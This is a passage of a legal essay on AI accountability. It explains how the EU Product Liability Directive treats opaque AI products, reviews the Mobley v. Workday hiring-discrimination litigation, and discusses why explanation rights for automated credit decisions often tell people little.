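The Omnibus postponed the August 2026 start date of the AI Act's high-risk rules for systems including those used in credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026). The lender may have longer still, because systems already in use when the rules take effect generally become subject to them only after a significant change to their design.

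### Paying for harm without explaining it

Unlike these laws, the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm such as a house fire caused by an AI product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether sold as a download or as an online service, and liability does not depend on fault.

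Suppose a trained model controls a home boiler. The boiler overheats and sets fire to the owner's kitchen, and nobody can work out why the model raised the temperature. Her claim could go like this:

1. She shows that her claim is plausible, for example with the remains of the boiler and its temperature records.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of updates. It limits this to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
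3. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the boiler was defective.
4. If the manufacturer does disclose it, she may still find the proof excessively difficult because of the product's technical complexity. She then needs to show only that a defect, or its link with the fire, is likely, and the court presumes the part she can't prove.
5. The manufacturer can try to disprove whatever the court has presumed.

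The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of this complexity and adds that a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. The manufacturer therefore bears most of the difficulty that opacity creates, and it has a better chance of rebutting the presumption if it understands its model or has tested it thoroughly.

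The owner can also claim against the model's maker if the boiler company integrated the model as a component and a defect in it made the boiler defective. Both companies can be liable to her for the full amount, which they then divide between themselves. Developers who supply open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is liable for defects the code causes.

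Manufacturers have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time made it impossible to discover the defect. A manufacturer might argue that this covers faults in a trained model, since nobody can find them by reading the weights. That argument seems weak if an ordinary test at high temperatures would have exposed the fault. It is stronger for an effect that researchers had not yet found, such as subliminal learning before 2025. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance. EU countries can restrict this defence.

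The directive partly addresses Nissenbaum's worry about companies that own software but disclaim responsibility for it. Under it, a company can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, though businesses can still divide the cost among themselves by contract.

The directive does the most to relieve people of having to explain a model, but it doesn't cover ordinary credit decisions, so it would not help the refused applicant recover her 400. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work, but not purely financial loss or discrimination alone. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability to make claims based on fault easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The applicant could seek compensation under the GDPR if the lender had broken its rules, but she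 would have to show that the breach caused her loss, and her corrected score of 0.57 was still too low.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on whether someone can sue the vendor of a decision tool concerns hiring. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software made by Workday. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, arguing that it had acted as their agent under federal anti-discrimination laws.

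In July 2024 the court allowed that theory to proceed. Akin's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed* reports that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. The court relied heavily on how much the software decided automatically. In 2025 it also provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. SGR's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* (2026) reports that the court has approved a notice to potential members of the group and ordered Workday to produce its customer list.

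Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March 2026, and Workday again asked the court to dismiss claims. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, reports that Judge Rita Lin largely refused to dismiss them in June. Duane Morris (2026) stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ruled in August on a dispute over what evidence the two sides had to exchange. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

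The plaintiffs may not have to explain how the software works. They are relying on disparate impact, a theory that a practice can be unlawful if it affects a protected group much more severely than others, even if nobody intended this. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 1,000 younger applicants and 100 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants over forty. People can calculate from records of outcomes that the older group advances at half the rate of the younger one, without examining the model. The vendor would probably want to understand its model better to defend itself, for instance by showing that the difference came from something relevant to the job.

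Mobley's theory would be much harder to use against the maker of the lender's model. That company published a general-purpose model and had no role in loan decisions, whereas Workday's customers allegedly let its software reject job applicants for them. A vendor that ran an automated loan-screening service for many lenders would look more like Workday, although courts would have to consider a claim against it under the separate law on credit.

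### Explanations that tell people very little

Companies can often give an explanation that looks adequate but tells people almost nothing. CK learned that Dun & Bradstreet had given her data equal weighting, but not why it considered her unable to pay €10 a month. An American lender can write "irregular income" on its notice without saying how irregular the income was or what would have been acceptable.

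Critics also expect some of the newer rights to have limited effects. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that Article 86 remains secondary to the GDPR right and is restricted to certain high-risk systems. The European consumer organization BEUC campaigned for Article 86, but insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A lender's statement that "an AI system assessed your application, mainly on the basis of your finances" would be clear and true but useless for challenging the decision.

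But people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action, according to Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from the Austrian social ministry. Even the poor information CK received helped her, because it contradicted the refusal and gave the court hearing her case good reason for doubt.

Her experience also shows a drawback of relying on individuals to enforce the law. The court's 2019 decision was still unenforced when the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Most people would give up much sooner over a phone contract. A duty to explain is likely to remain a formality unless regulators check the explanations, which is easier for counterfactuals than for attributions.
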